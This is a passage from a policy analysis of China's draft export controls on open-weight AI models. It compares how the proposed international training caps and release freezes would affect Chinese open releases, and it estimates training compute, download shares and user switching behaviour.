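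The form must identify the exporter and the recipient, and state the technology's destination, use and value. These requirements suit a contract between two companies better than an upload to Hugging Face, which anyone can download for free. But an open licence authorises use abroad, and companies have treated publication as requiring registration. The announcement sets no waiting period and gives no grounds for refusal, so for now the duty to register gives MOFCOM information more than a veto.

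DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) carried the news late on October 22, citing Yuyuan Tantian, and reported that both companies had then completed open releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). If MOFCOM accepts registrations in advance, registering need not delay a launch.

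State media presented the registrations as reassuring. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes Yuyuan Tantian as saying that companies can carry on commercially "as usual". The founder of a Chinese AI startup told 财联社 that smaller companies used to have to guess what the rules allowed, and had held back abroad to be safe. For them a clear procedure may be an improvement, even if it adds paperwork. But the Dacheng lawyers were still waiting for detailed instructions on how to comply.

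*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, points out that DeepSeek's models were already in use around the world, so the registration did not open any new market. A new model above the threshold is a better test. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, nineteen days after the duty began. The October reports of registrations name only DeepSeek and MiniMax, but there is no sign that the new procedure delayed Moonshot. The company met its promised date, publishing the weights twelve days after the launch, compared with eleven for K3 in July by Cheung and Wang's dates.

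The public could comment on the draft until November 15. MOFCOM took about a year to finalise the catalogue revision it proposed at the end of 2022 and about six months to finalise the one it proposed in January 2025, so the interim arrangement may last well into 2027. Officials could still change the thresholds or the terms of the automatic licences in the final text.

### Which risks might lead Beijing to close the models

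The automatic licences will last only as long as officials think open releases are safe enough. In August, two months before the announcement, Webster considered what might change their minds. At the July conference, Xi had praised open source and then turned to risk awareness and control. Webster reads the speech as evidence that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them, though some commentators had taken the praise as an unconditional endorsement. The Wire China also noticed both themes and suggested that limits might now be necessary.

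Webster thinks political dissent is unlikely to trigger restrictions, although foreigners often expect it to be the deciding factor. A dissident could in theory run an uncensored copy of a model at home, but the best models need expensive hardware, and reaching a large Chinese audience means using platforms that check identities and monitor posts. The October draft is consistent with this view, since MOFCOM's explanation of the AI items is about attacks on critical systems and loss of control over the technology.

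Hacking is a more likely trigger. The joint American and British test found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, but that its safeguards did not prevent hacking attempts. Beijing had therefore already accepted some risk of misuse. Releasing a Chinese open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would be a harder decision, since criminals could use it to attack Chinese systems. Webster adds that China could face recriminations like those over the Covid pandemic if investigators traced a disaster to a Chinese model.

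Webster still doubts that any particular test score would decide the matter. An attacker also needs skill, computing power and a motive, and officials may see few groups that lack only a better model. A senior engineer at Z.ai similarly told Cheung and Wang that few people could run the largest models on a threatening scale, and that the one rival able to do so, the United States, has stronger models of its own. But running a large model does not take a state's resources. Ten H200 chips can hold a compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro, and renting them at $4 per chip-hour would cost $40 an hour. The attacker who used a DeepSeek model to help break into South Korean banks did not need state-scale computing either.

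Biological or chemical weapons could also prompt a change. Webster thinks a convincing demonstration, even in a laboratory, might get leaders' attention. Officials could respond by requiring developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or to train models to refuse certain requests, and Chinese rules on generative AI already cover several stages of development. For open weights, removing the data is the stronger protection, because users can undo refusals with further training. Moonshot took this approach to the risk of hacking when it left security data out of K3.1 Pro's training.

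Officials may also feel able to wait because American companies will probably meet new dangers before Chinese ones do. Webster puts the American lead at roughly six months, enough time to see what goes wrong and hold back a Chinese release. AsiaOne reports that in September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents with advanced AI, which could warn Chinese officials sooner. But the lead is shrinking. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after a closed model first reached the same general level, which leaves a government little time to learn of a danger, understand it and stop a company that has already announced a release date.

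All this assumes that companies want to keep publishing weights. Webster notes that they might stop on their own, as Alibaba did for a time for commercial reasons.

### Expendable or protected

The rules support two opposite conclusions about how much Beijing values open release. One is that the government has shown it could do without open release. Companies used to decide for themselves whether to publish a very large model, but they must now register it and will later need a licence. The ministries could stop granting licences automatically for models above a certain size, or for one company, without new legislation. The spokesperson also said the ministries would keep adjusting the catalogue as technology develops.

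As Webster observes, the Chinese government could always have stopped a company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. The October rules gave it a regular procedure for doing so, which lets MOFCOM learn of a release in advance and gives companies a clearer idea of what officials want.

The details of the draft better support the other view, that the government created an exception to protect open release. Officials had a ready-made proposal for security assessments of frontier models but did not adopt it. They gave published models easier terms than closed ones, even though publication spreads the technology further. They then let a model 40 percent above the size threshold be released on schedule.

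A less generous explanation for the exception is that the controls may be meant mainly to keep foreign companies from buying Chinese technology cheaply, and only secondarily for safety. Cui Fan, a trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), says the catalogue helps prevent cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked" by others. A foreign buyer that takes over a company like Manus gets something its rivals lack, whereas published weights give nobody an exclusive advantage. On this account, officials exempted open release because it did not worry them much, rather than because they prized it.

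That may be partly true, but it does not explain why the spokesperson listed encouraging open source among the main considerations behind the AI entries. MOFCOM spoke of building an open-source "innovation ecosystem" and mentioned the Global South separately, in connection with training and WAICO. The exception therefore shows that Beijing wants Chinese companies to keep publishing, probably at least as much for the benefits to domestic developers and chipmakers as for influence abroad.

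Nobody yet knows how much risk officials would accept to keep the exception. K3.1 Pro was an easier case because Moonshot had already removed the most sensitive data and the model still trailed the leading American ones. MOFCOM will face a harder decision when a company applies to publish a model that can hack as well as Mythos. It will then have to issue the automatic licence or find a reason to withhold it.

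## Which kinds of pause would stop open releases

China could restrict open releases on its own by refusing licences. An international pause could restrict them too, but most plans for one are mainly about training, and their authors often leave open what companies could still publish. The possible designs fall into four groups:

- A training cap bans training runs above a set number of FLOP and leaves publication alone.
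- A cap with a release limit also bans the publication of weights above some threshold. If a company had finished a large model before the cap but not yet published it, the weights would have to stay private.
- A full release freeze bans the publication of any new weights, however small the model.
- Paced progress slows training without stopping it, and lets companies publish models that pass safety tests.

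Only the full freeze would end all open releases. It would also affect developers far beyond the Chinese companies, because a model adapted from an existing one is also a new set of weights. Google could not publish the next Gemma, and Sunbird could not publish its next Ugandan translation model, though hardly anyone considers such a model dangerous. Under the other designs, the effect on open releases depends on where the drafters set the thresholds and what the tests measure.

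### What the proposals would do

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would first need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

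The draft caps training, and none of its fifteen articles bans publishing weights. Two of its rules could still restrict releases. One lets inspectors from either country refuse a training run, and the article on training does not limit their reasons. An American inspector could refuse the run for a small new Qwen model because Alibaba planned to publish it, and a Chinese inspector could refuse a run for Google's Gemma on the same grounds.

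The draft also bars countries from publishing or otherwise sharing prohibited research, which could include methods that make training much cheaper. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. The new optimizer is meant to help the model learn more from each token of text. Under the draft, Moonshot might be free to publish a model's weights but not the paper explaining how it trained the model.

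Scher and colleagues probably saw no need to ban publication because they want the cap in place before anyone trains a dangerous model, so there would be no such model to publish. They still treat open release as a problem in the meantime, and suggest that Washington work with Beijing now to "establish open-model-weight and evaluation standards" for risks such as biological weapons.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants every UN member to sign a treaty that would stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed. A model would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 weights, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or was expected to be more capable than GPT-4. The proposal does not mention publishing weights, but it would require an international agency to approve deployments and "only allow deployment of models after no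 dangerous capabilities are present". Publishing a model's weights presumably counts as deploying it, so open releases would face a safety test as well as the training cap.

The comparison with GPT-4 is the strictest part of the proposal. Models that run on a good home computer had caught up with GPT-4 by August 2025, so the proposal, read literally, would stop companies from training many new ones.

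ControlAI, another campaign group, presents *A Narrow Path* as a plan to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. Under the plan, national regulators would license developers and allow them to deploy a model only after they had made a valid safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough to use. Companies that sell access can rely partly on filters and on monitoring customers. Developers lose both safeguards when they publish a model's weights, so they would find it harder to make the case for a powerful open model, even if the regulator applied the same standard to everyone.

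The best-known call for paced progress came on September 12, 2026, a date given in The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The essay proposes three steps:

1. Leading companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
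2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the third step would involve China. If American companies slowed down and no agreement with Beijing followed, Moonshot and Alibaba could keep releasing open models, which would probably be closer in capability to the leading American models.

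In a statement Anthropic published two months earlier, Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", the term Chinese officials use. He called for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The industry proposals he welcomed would exempt less capable models from startups and universities. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree to them.

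The statement also calls for tighter controls on chips and action against companies that train their models on answers from American models. Amodei believes this practice has brought Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier. If these measures worked, Chinese companies could release models as freely as before, but the models would be weaker. Anthropic competes with those companies and has reportedly lobbied for restrictions on their models, but Amodei denies that the aim is to protect its business.

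| Proposal | Limit on training | What it would mean for publication | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP for new models, 10^23 for further training of existing ones | No ban on publishing weights; inspectors can refuse a training run | Training cap |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 weights, or more capable than GPT-4 | Weights not mentioned; an agency approves deployment | Training cap with safety tests |
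| *A Narrow Path* | Licences for developers | Deployment requires a safety case | Licensing with safety tests |
| Amodei, with the earlier statement by Anthropic | Slower progress, no halt | No ban; tests for all sufficiently capable models | Paced progress |

In China, Chen Bing and Huang Li have proposed that developers keep the most sensitive models unpublished, which is the closest proposal to a cap with a release limit. A full release freeze, which would end every open release, has less support. Among prominent advocates of slowing down, Scher and colleagues and PauseAI do not ask for one, and Amodei rejects it.

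### Why anyone would restrict weights in particular

The American export controls of June 2026 show how much easier it is to withdraw a closed model than an open one. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off the two restricted models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Moonshot could not do that with Kimi K3, because other people hold copies of the weights and can go on sharing them.

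Published models are also easier to misuse, because users can train away the safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to their own task, and standard tests often missed the change. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

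Further training is also hard to police. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. They calculate that such a cluster could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. At that rate, a group that kept training a strong published model would pass the limit for further training, 10^23 operations, after 73 days, and inspectors would have no routine way of noticing. Training a new model up to the 10^24 cap on the same chips would take two years, so starting from published weights would save a rule-breaker most of the work.

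Nobody can recall published weights, which also makes a treaty's mistakes harder to correct. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. Scher and colleagues therefore let the head of their technical body immediately change the thresholds for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. A lower threshold would stop the next training run, but it would not affect a model already published under the old one.

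The technology companies behind the July letter against regulation claimed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus from ordinary materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years. The letter's case is stronger for software, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. Amodei would settle the question by testing each model, which makes sense only if testers remove a published model's refusals, as an attacker would.

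Such a test would reward developers for leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro, but the model kept most of its hacking ability. Whether it would pass depends on a standard that nobody has set yet.

### Which models a compute limit would catch

The rule of thumb already applied to China's draft thresholds also shows how a treaty's cap would affect particular models:

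training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per active weight for each token. Processing the token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more.

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 8.2 billion weights. If Alibaba trained it on the same 36 trillion tokens as the larger Qwen 3 model used in Singapore, training took 6 × 8.2 billion × 36 trillion, or about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's limit of 10^24 would have stopped it, even though it is small enough to run on a laptop. PauseAI's limit of 10^25 would not have, nor would a limit of 10^26, the figure in China's draft export rules. The token count is less certain than the number of weights, but the model would exceed MIRI's limit with any count above about 20 trillion.

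Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 32 billion active weights, and *Kimi K2* reports that it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, three times MIRI's limit of 10^24. Kimi K3's training computation can be estimated from the 104 billion active weights of K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built from K3. K3 is almost certainly over MIRI's limit too, because staying under it would have meant training on no more than 1.6 trillion tokens, about a tenth of what Moonshot used for K2. With as many tokens as K2, K3 would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under PauseAI's limit on computation. However, K3's 2.8 trillion weights put it well over PauseAI's limit on size.

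| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Under MIRI's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) | 0.9 billion | 5.6 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | Allowed, with inspectors' approval |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 8.6 × 10^23 | Allowed, with inspectors' approval |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 1.8 × 10^24 | Banned |
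| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 7 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion (assumed) | 9.7 × 10^24 | Banned |

The 32-billion-weight Qwen 3 probably took more than twice as much computation to train as Kimi K2, which has about thirty times as many weights in total. Developers train small models on enormous amounts of text so that they will perform well on cheap hardware. A low cap on training FLOP therefore restricts the makers of small models more than one would expect from the models' size, while a limit on the number of weights barely affects them.

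This matters to local-language projects because they rely on small models. On the same assumptions, training either of the Qwen 3 models behind Sunflower would take more than 10^24 FLOP. Under MIRI's cap, Alibaba could not train successors to them in the same way, and Google could not train models that need similar compute. A developer could still train a 32-billion-weight model on about 5 trillion tokens, or a 5-billion-weight one on about 33 trillion. The smaller model might serve Sunbird quite well, since the Gemma 4 version of Sunflower is about that size.

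Scher and colleagues would also let the technical body allow larger training runs for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. A translation system might qualify, but a general-purpose model that many teams could adapt for translation probably would not, because people could adapt it for other uses too.

A cap at 10^26 FLOP would allow every model in the table, including K3, and would affect only the largest developers. Local projects would continue to get base models as before. The effect of a pause on Sunbird or AI Singapore therefore depends on where the cap is set, since a cap at 10^24 would freeze most of the models they build on.

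### Local fine-tuning and the models already published

No pause, however designed, would take back the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, and they write that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". Their draft therefore sets a separate limit on further training, to keep people from improving these models much.

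That limit allows most local adaptation. The main stage of training for the larger Sunflower took eight hours on eight H200 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s. Even at full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would have performed about 2.3 × 10^20 operations. That is just over 2 percent of the amount that needs inspectors' approval and less than 0.25 percent of the amount that is banned, so Sunbird could repeat the project every month without needing approval.

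A more ambitious project would need permission. A national programme that trained a 32-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens of its own languages would use about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. It would have to report the run in advance, give the technical body supervised access to its code and all its training data, and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to agree to the run. Some governments would find this humiliating, especially those that chose open weights to avoid depending on Washington or Beijing. If the programme trained the same model on about 520 billion tokens, the run would be large enough to be banned.

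The companies that make the largest models would reach the limit sooner, because training on each token takes more compute when more weights are active. Moonshot would reach 10^23 with K3 after about 160 billion tokens, 1 percent of the number it used to train K2. That might be enough for modest improvements, but probably not for post-training as heavy as that which turned K3 into K3.1 Pro. The draft sets the limit for each run and does not specify whether several runs on the same model count together. If they did not, a company could try to split one large upgrade into several smaller ones, though inspectors could refuse to approve them.

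Other wordings would restrict fine-tuning much more. PauseAI's proposed agency would have to approve new training runs for models above a certain size, such as 1 billion weights. If fine-tuning counts as a training run, Sunbird would need international approval for eight hours of work, because the rule depends on the model's size, not on how much training the team adds. A ban on all further training, however brief, would make Sunflower illegal even if Qwen 3 stayed free to download. Enforcing such a ban would mean checking ordinary computers, since anyone with a good graphics card can adapt a small model at home.

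Governments have more control over the chips that run the models. MIRI's draft limits an unmonitored machine to the equivalent of 16 H100s in memory as well as speed, which is 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A ministry could keep running a compressed DeepSeek V4 on its own machine within that limit, but it would have to move Kimi K3, which needs more memory, to a declared facility that inspectors could visit. A country outside the agreement could still download both models, but members would normally refuse to sell it the chips to run them.

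## What China would lose and keep if open releases stopped

A release freeze would affect only future models, and all published copies of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi would stay in use. How much influence China would lose depends on how much the use of its models relies on new releases and how long people would keep using the old ones.

### Old models and recent downloads

Growth figures make new releases look decisive. Lambert and Brand counted 339 million cumulative downloads of open models by March 2025 and 2.04 billion by March 2026:

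(2.04 − 0.339) / 2.04 ≈ 0.83

About 83 percent of the downloads came in the last twelve months. For Chinese models alone, the share is 92 percent, as their total downloads rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion.

A freeze in March 2025 would not necessarily have prevented 83 percent of the downloads, because the calculation counts downloads by date, regardless of when the model was released. Someone who downloaded Qwen 2.5 in February 2026 adds to the recent total, although Alibaba released that model in September 2024.

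Lambert and Brand's lists for May 2026 allow a rough estimate of what share of recent downloads went to older models. The lists name the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes, with 2.35 billion downloads in all. The 44 of these 70 models that came out before March 2025 have 1.52 billion downloads. All tracked models together had only 339 million by March 2025, so the 44 older ones must have gained at least 1.18 billion afterwards, which is at least 59 percent of what the 70 models gained in that time. The same calculation for the Chinese models on the lists gives at least 52 percent.

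Both percentages are probably too high. Lambert and Brand's figure of 339 million excludes some early downloads that the May lists may include. Lists ranked by lifetime downloads also favour older models. Even so, about half of recent downloads seem to have gone to models that a freeze in March 2025 would not have affected. China would also have kept some of the other half, because many people who chose Qwen 3 that summer could have used Qwen 2.5 instead.

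Meta's Llama is the closest precedent for a pause, because Meta released few open models in the year after Llama 4 came out in April 2025. Llama's cumulative downloads still rose by 152 million in six months, from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026. Zhang reports a later Hugging Face count of 227 million downloads for Meta's open models in about six months of 2026. Some of these downloads probably come from old programs that fetch the same file repeatedly. But developers starting new projects had mostly switched to other models. Llama's share of new derivatives fell from 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent in February 2026, and Llama dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten.

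If only Chinese companies had to stop releasing open models, Qwen would probably end up like Llama, with many downloads but few new projects built on it. If everyone had to stop, Qwen's users would have no newer open model to move to.

### How long users stay with a model

A few customers with enormous workloads probably switch models quickly, while many smaller ones stay where they are. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper using OpenRouter's account-level records up to April 2026, found that on average only 35 percent of the ten models that processed the most tokens were still in the top ten twelve weeks later. The figure was 80 percent when models were ranked by number of requests.

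Developers held their positions much better than individual models did. After twelve weeks, 85 percent of the top ten developers by tokens were still in the top ten. They do this partly by replacing their own models, so that users move from one version of DeepSeek to the next. A freeze would prevent that for open models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's traffic up to November 2025, found that open models that stop improving tend to lose share, while a capable newcomer can win substantial use within weeks. In early 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together handled more than half of all open-model tokens. By late 2025, no single open model handled more than about a quarter. Some early users of a model stayed much longer than those who came later, apparently because it suited their task unusually well.

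People who run models on their own machines seem slower to change. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to find computers that ran Ollama, a free program for hosting open models, and answered requests without a password. The standard versions of Llama 3 and Mistral appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data. Models that Ollama labels as Qwen's second generation, which include Qwen 2.5 and some small DeepSeek models, made up 21 percent of sightings. Qwen 3 made up about 6.5 percent, although it was available for most of the year. Operators rarely updated Ollama itself either. For each of five security flaws, fewer than 3 percent of the computers running a vulnerable version later moved to a fixed one.

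Computers left open to the whole internet tend to belong to careless operators, so this sample is weak evidence about banks or ministries. Careful operators may also be slow to change, because they have already tested one version and adjusted their prompts to it. Li, He and colleagues (2026) suggest this explanation in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, a study of requests seen by AI Ping, a Chinese service that compares companies hosting open models. In the last quarter of 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 received 32 percent of requests for the leading open models, compared with about 25 percent for the newer V3.2. Li and colleagues caution that they cannot measure from their data how quickly users replace old versions.

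Scientists are switching models faster than they used to. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 models across 108,514 papers that cited them and measured how long each model's use stayed above half its peak. That period was 23 percent shorter for each later year of release. Models released in 2019 reached peak use after four years, and those released in 2023 after a year and a half. After Trišović adjusted for release year, open weights made little difference. Newer models probably displace older ones, though Trišović notes that the data do not prove it. If they do, a worldwide freeze on open releases would slow the decline of existing open models, except where closed models took their users.

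Nobody can force users of an open model to stop using it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) records that Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026. When a provider shuts down a closed model, every request to it fails. A ministry that has Qwen 3 on its own servers can still run the model in 2030 if it keeps the hardware working.

### What China would lose under each kind of pause

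A freeze would damage developer attention more than any other benefit. Downloads of DeepSeek's early models rose sharply at release and flattened after several weeks, according to *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025). Companies renew attention by releasing new models, and Z.ai, for example, relies on praise from abroad to sell in China. A full freeze would also stop developers from publishing derivatives. At the rate Hugging Face recorded in 2026, there would be about 70,000 fewer public derivatives of Qwen a year, though teams could still adapt it privately. A training cap, by contrast, would let companies keep releasing and adapting models below the limit.

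Stopping open releases would put less money at risk than one might expect from how much the models are used. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* reports that in mid-April 2026, open models processed 48 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter but brought in only 15 percent of the spending. Much of that 15 percent goes to the companies that host the models, which often did not develop them. A freeze would not restrict paid services, and neither would China's own draft export controls.

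The effect would vary by company. ByteDance, whose main models are closed, would lose almost nothing, and Alibaba could still sell cloud services. Moonshot and DeepSeek would lose their way of reaching foreign customers who refuse to send data to China. Moonshot might license new weights privately to American hosts, if the freeze allowed it and Chinese officials granted an export licence. A training cap might improve the companies' finances by cutting their largest expense.

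China would keep its material for diplomacy longer than it would keep developers' attention. The treaty that founded WAICO, the 5,000 training places and the weather-warning system do not depend on new weights, and officials could still point to the models already published, including more than 460 in Alibaba's Qwen family. But Chatham House warns that limits on foreign access to the weights would make Chinese models less appealing. A Chinese delegation would have a weaker case if it offered three-year-old models while American companies sold much better ones.

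China would lose little influence over standards, because open weights have given it little. Conventions for AI agents can also spread through paid services and official proposals. How much goodwill China would lose is unknown. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese technology might view China more favorably, but nobody has measured whether they do.

The table sums up these judgements for a cap of 10^25 FLOP and a release limit at the same level, which would allow new small models but no large successor to Kimi K3. It assumes that the rules bind every country for at least two years and that closed models keep improving under a full freeze. The word in brackets rates the evidence. "Strong" means the result follows from how published weights work, "fair" that usage data from similar situations support it, and "weak" that it rests on argument or a few cases.

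| What China has | Training cap | Cap with release limit | Full release freeze | Paced progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies already in use | Kept (strong) | Kept (strong) | Kept (strong), though users drift to closed models (fair) | Kept (strong) |
| Developer attention | Small loss (fair) | Moderate loss, mostly for the largest models (fair) | Large loss, growing each year (fair) | Little loss if models pass the tests (weak) |
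| API and cloud income | Possible gain from lower training costs (weak) | Little change (weak) | Some loss abroad, mainly for startups (weak) | Little change (weak) |
| Material for diplomacy | Small loss (weak) | Small loss (weak) | Moderate loss after the first year or two (weak) | Little loss (weak) |
| Influence over standards | Little change (weak) | Little change (weak) | Small loss (weak) | Little change (weak) |
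| Goodwill | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Why a freeze might cost China more than the United States

Open release sets China's offer apart. Webster observes that American AI companies keep even their older models closed, while China apparently shares its best with everyone. If it stopped releasing new weights, Moonshot would be another seller of a paid service, with fewer chips than OpenAI and more customers who distrust it. The leading American companies would keep their main business, since they could improve GPT and Claude and sell access to both without releasing weights.

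Closed models earned 85 percent of the money spent on OpenRouter from 52 percent of the tokens, or about five times as much per token as open models. If open releases stopped, OpenAI and Google would lose gpt-oss and Gemma, which are sidelines for them. Nvidia and Amazon would lose more, because open models help them sell chips and cloud services, but they could still sell both without open models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, by contrast, have built their international reputations on published weights.

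Open models have also been winning customers on price, and a freeze would interrupt that. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites research that found closed models processing about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025, at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American companies had only 23 percent of the traffic, although their total use was still rising. The two shares are not fully comparable, because some of the remaining traffic in 2026 went to closed models from smaller companies. But the shift was large, and Chinese companies gained much of the traffic that moved by releasing one model after another.

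### Why it might cost little, or even help

A freeze would also stop China's open competitors, which are now well behind. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's figures for the first seven months of the year. The largest new Chinese open model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. In five of those months, the largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion. Most American open models above 100 billion weights released in that period were Chinese models that American companies had fine-tuned, compressed or converted for particular hardware.

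The gap is wide in science too. In Dunivin's data, Qwen appeared in 22.0 percent of the papers that relied on a single model family, compared with 1.9 percent for Google's Gemma and 0.7 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss. During a worldwide freeze, researchers who want open weights would have roughly these models to choose from.

American companies have recently begun to catch up, with models such as Amazon's Ergo and Reflection's Beam. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 84 days ahead of Ergo. A freeze would preserve that lead by ending the effort to close it. Munga thinks competitive American products could win over African developers, but under a freeze those products could not be released as new open weights.

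China's lead is less complete than that figure suggests, because American models still rank first in four of Lambert and Brand's seven size classes. A team that wants a small model for a local language can already choose between Qwen and Gemma, and a freeze would preserve Gemma's position too. China's advantage is clearest among the largest models, which few users abroad can run themselves.

A lead in open models is also worth less if fewer people want them. If closed services improved quickly, Qwen could end up with most of a shrinking market.

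### How long the freeze lasts, and whether closed models improve

A simple calculation shows how much these two conditions matter. Suppose a freeze had begun in early December 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and closed models had kept improving. The lag would have grown as follows:

| Length of freeze | Lag of the best open model | The same lag in December 2026 would mean using the best closed model of |
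|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 9 months | March 2026 |
| 1 year | About 15 months | September 2025 |
| 2 years | About 27 months | September 2024 |
| 5 years | About 63 months | September 2021 |

The two-year comparison falls just before OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used model that reasoned at length before answering. A two-year lag would hardly matter for translating a health leaflet, but few programmers would accept it. The five-year comparison falls before ChatGPT existed. The rows for longer lags are less certain because progress may not continue at the same pace.

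If a frontier pause stopped closed models too, Chinese models would stay about three months of progress behind American ones. The gap might grow once, because American companies could still start selling stronger models that they had trained before the pause but not released. After that, neither side could get further ahead. Users of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have little reason to leave it, and hosts could make it cheaper to run and build better tools around it. China would lose the publicity of new launches but keep most of the influence its open models already give it.

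China's existing open models would probably keep their advantage for about a year if closed models kept improving. Many customers will accept a somewhat weaker model at a much lower price, and switching a working system to another model takes effort. Only 36 percent of the applications on OpenRouter used more than one model in the latest month that *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* covers. But the price advantage could shrink. The average price customers paid on OpenRouter fell by about half between January 2024 and April 2026. If closed models became both cheaper and much better, users of the existing open models would have more reason to switch.

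If open releases stopped, developers who rent models for coding might switch to other models within months, and scientists within a year or two. A ministry that runs an old model on its own servers could stay much longer, especially if its data is not allowed to leave the country. In a long freeze, China would therefore lose the most ambitious developers first and keep the users who value control over their own systems.

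The effect on China also depends on who follows the freeze. If it bound only Chinese companies, or if American ones ignored it, Gemma and Ergo would keep improving while China could neither release new models nor protect its lead. That would be worse for China than having no freeze.

### Closure that might happen anyway

A freeze costs China only the releases that it would otherwise have had. If L is the value of the releases that a freeze would stop, and p is the chance that they would have ended anyway, then:

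expected cost of the freeze = (1 − p) × L

If p were 40 percent, for example, China would lose 60 percent of the full value under the freeze. Nobody has a reliable estimate of p, but it is surely higher for the largest models than for small ones.

Companies could close their best models for business reasons, as Alibaba did for a time with its Max line. DeepSeek has promised to keep developing open models, but it might stop if it ran short of money or came under pressure from shareholders. Beijing could also close the largest models by ending the automatic export licences provided for in its draft rules.

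Neither the companies nor the government has shown much interest in closing small models, which are well below the draft's size threshold and help Alibaba attract developers to its cloud. Small models also account for nearly all downloads. Wallstreetcn reports that among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under 1 billion weights account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion for 1 percent. That count includes all kinds of models, even small search tools, so it overstates the dominance of small language models. Still, if Chinese companies closed only their largest models, China would lose its most impressive launches but keep most of its downloads.

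This comparison suggests that China would lose more from a full freeze, because it would stop the release of small models that companies would probably have kept publishing. Projects like Sunflower also depend on those models. A cap with a release limit would mainly affect the largest models, which companies are most likely to stop releasing openly anyway.

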